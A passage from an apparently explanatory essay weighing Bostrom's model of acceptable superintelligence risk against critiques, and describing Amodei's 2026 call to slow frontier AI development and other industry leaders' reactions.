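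Caring about humanity's future lowers the acceptable risk most when the expected benefits are modest. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years. If superintelligence would extend those 40 years to 60, this concern lowers the greatest risk worth taking from 33 to 20 per cent. If it would extend them to 1,400, the limit falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. This person would have to care far more about humanity's future for it to outweigh such a large benefit.

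One forum critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth studying separately. He added that governments already spend much more on living citizens than on future generations. The critic answered that policies on nuclear waste and climate change show concern for people not yet born. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that most people care somewhat about future generations, but less than about themselves.

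The simplest model also treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Another forum critic pointed out that almost everyone would find the second option horrifying. Bostrom replied that the figure shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He is right about what the model proves, but his abstract says that even high risks of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", so readers may understandably take it as advice, and Haggstrom worries that policymakers will.

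### The call to slow down in 2026

Haggstrom especially feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to push ahead. Instead, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

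Few people expect more from AI than Amodei does, so by his own account the delay would forfeit large benefits. At today's death rate, about 1.5 per cent of people would die in two years. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, two years of delay would have to reduce it to about 8.6 per cent to break even under the formula. That seems a modest target if researchers use the time well, but nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to check whether they have met it.

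Bostrom's model also supports a delay of a year or two if it comes when AGI is available or nearly so. A slowdown in 2026 would fit his advice only if AGI is close. If AGI is still ten years away, his argument would favour continuing now and pausing later, although companies that had never practised slowing down together might find it harder to start then.

Other leaders were divided. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Donald Trump vowed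 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

If only some companies slow down, patients may wait longer for the treatments those companies would have helped develop, while the risk from everyone else's systems stays the same. A company that pauses alone can still make its own models safer, but if a rival launches first, people's survival will depend on the rival's precautions.
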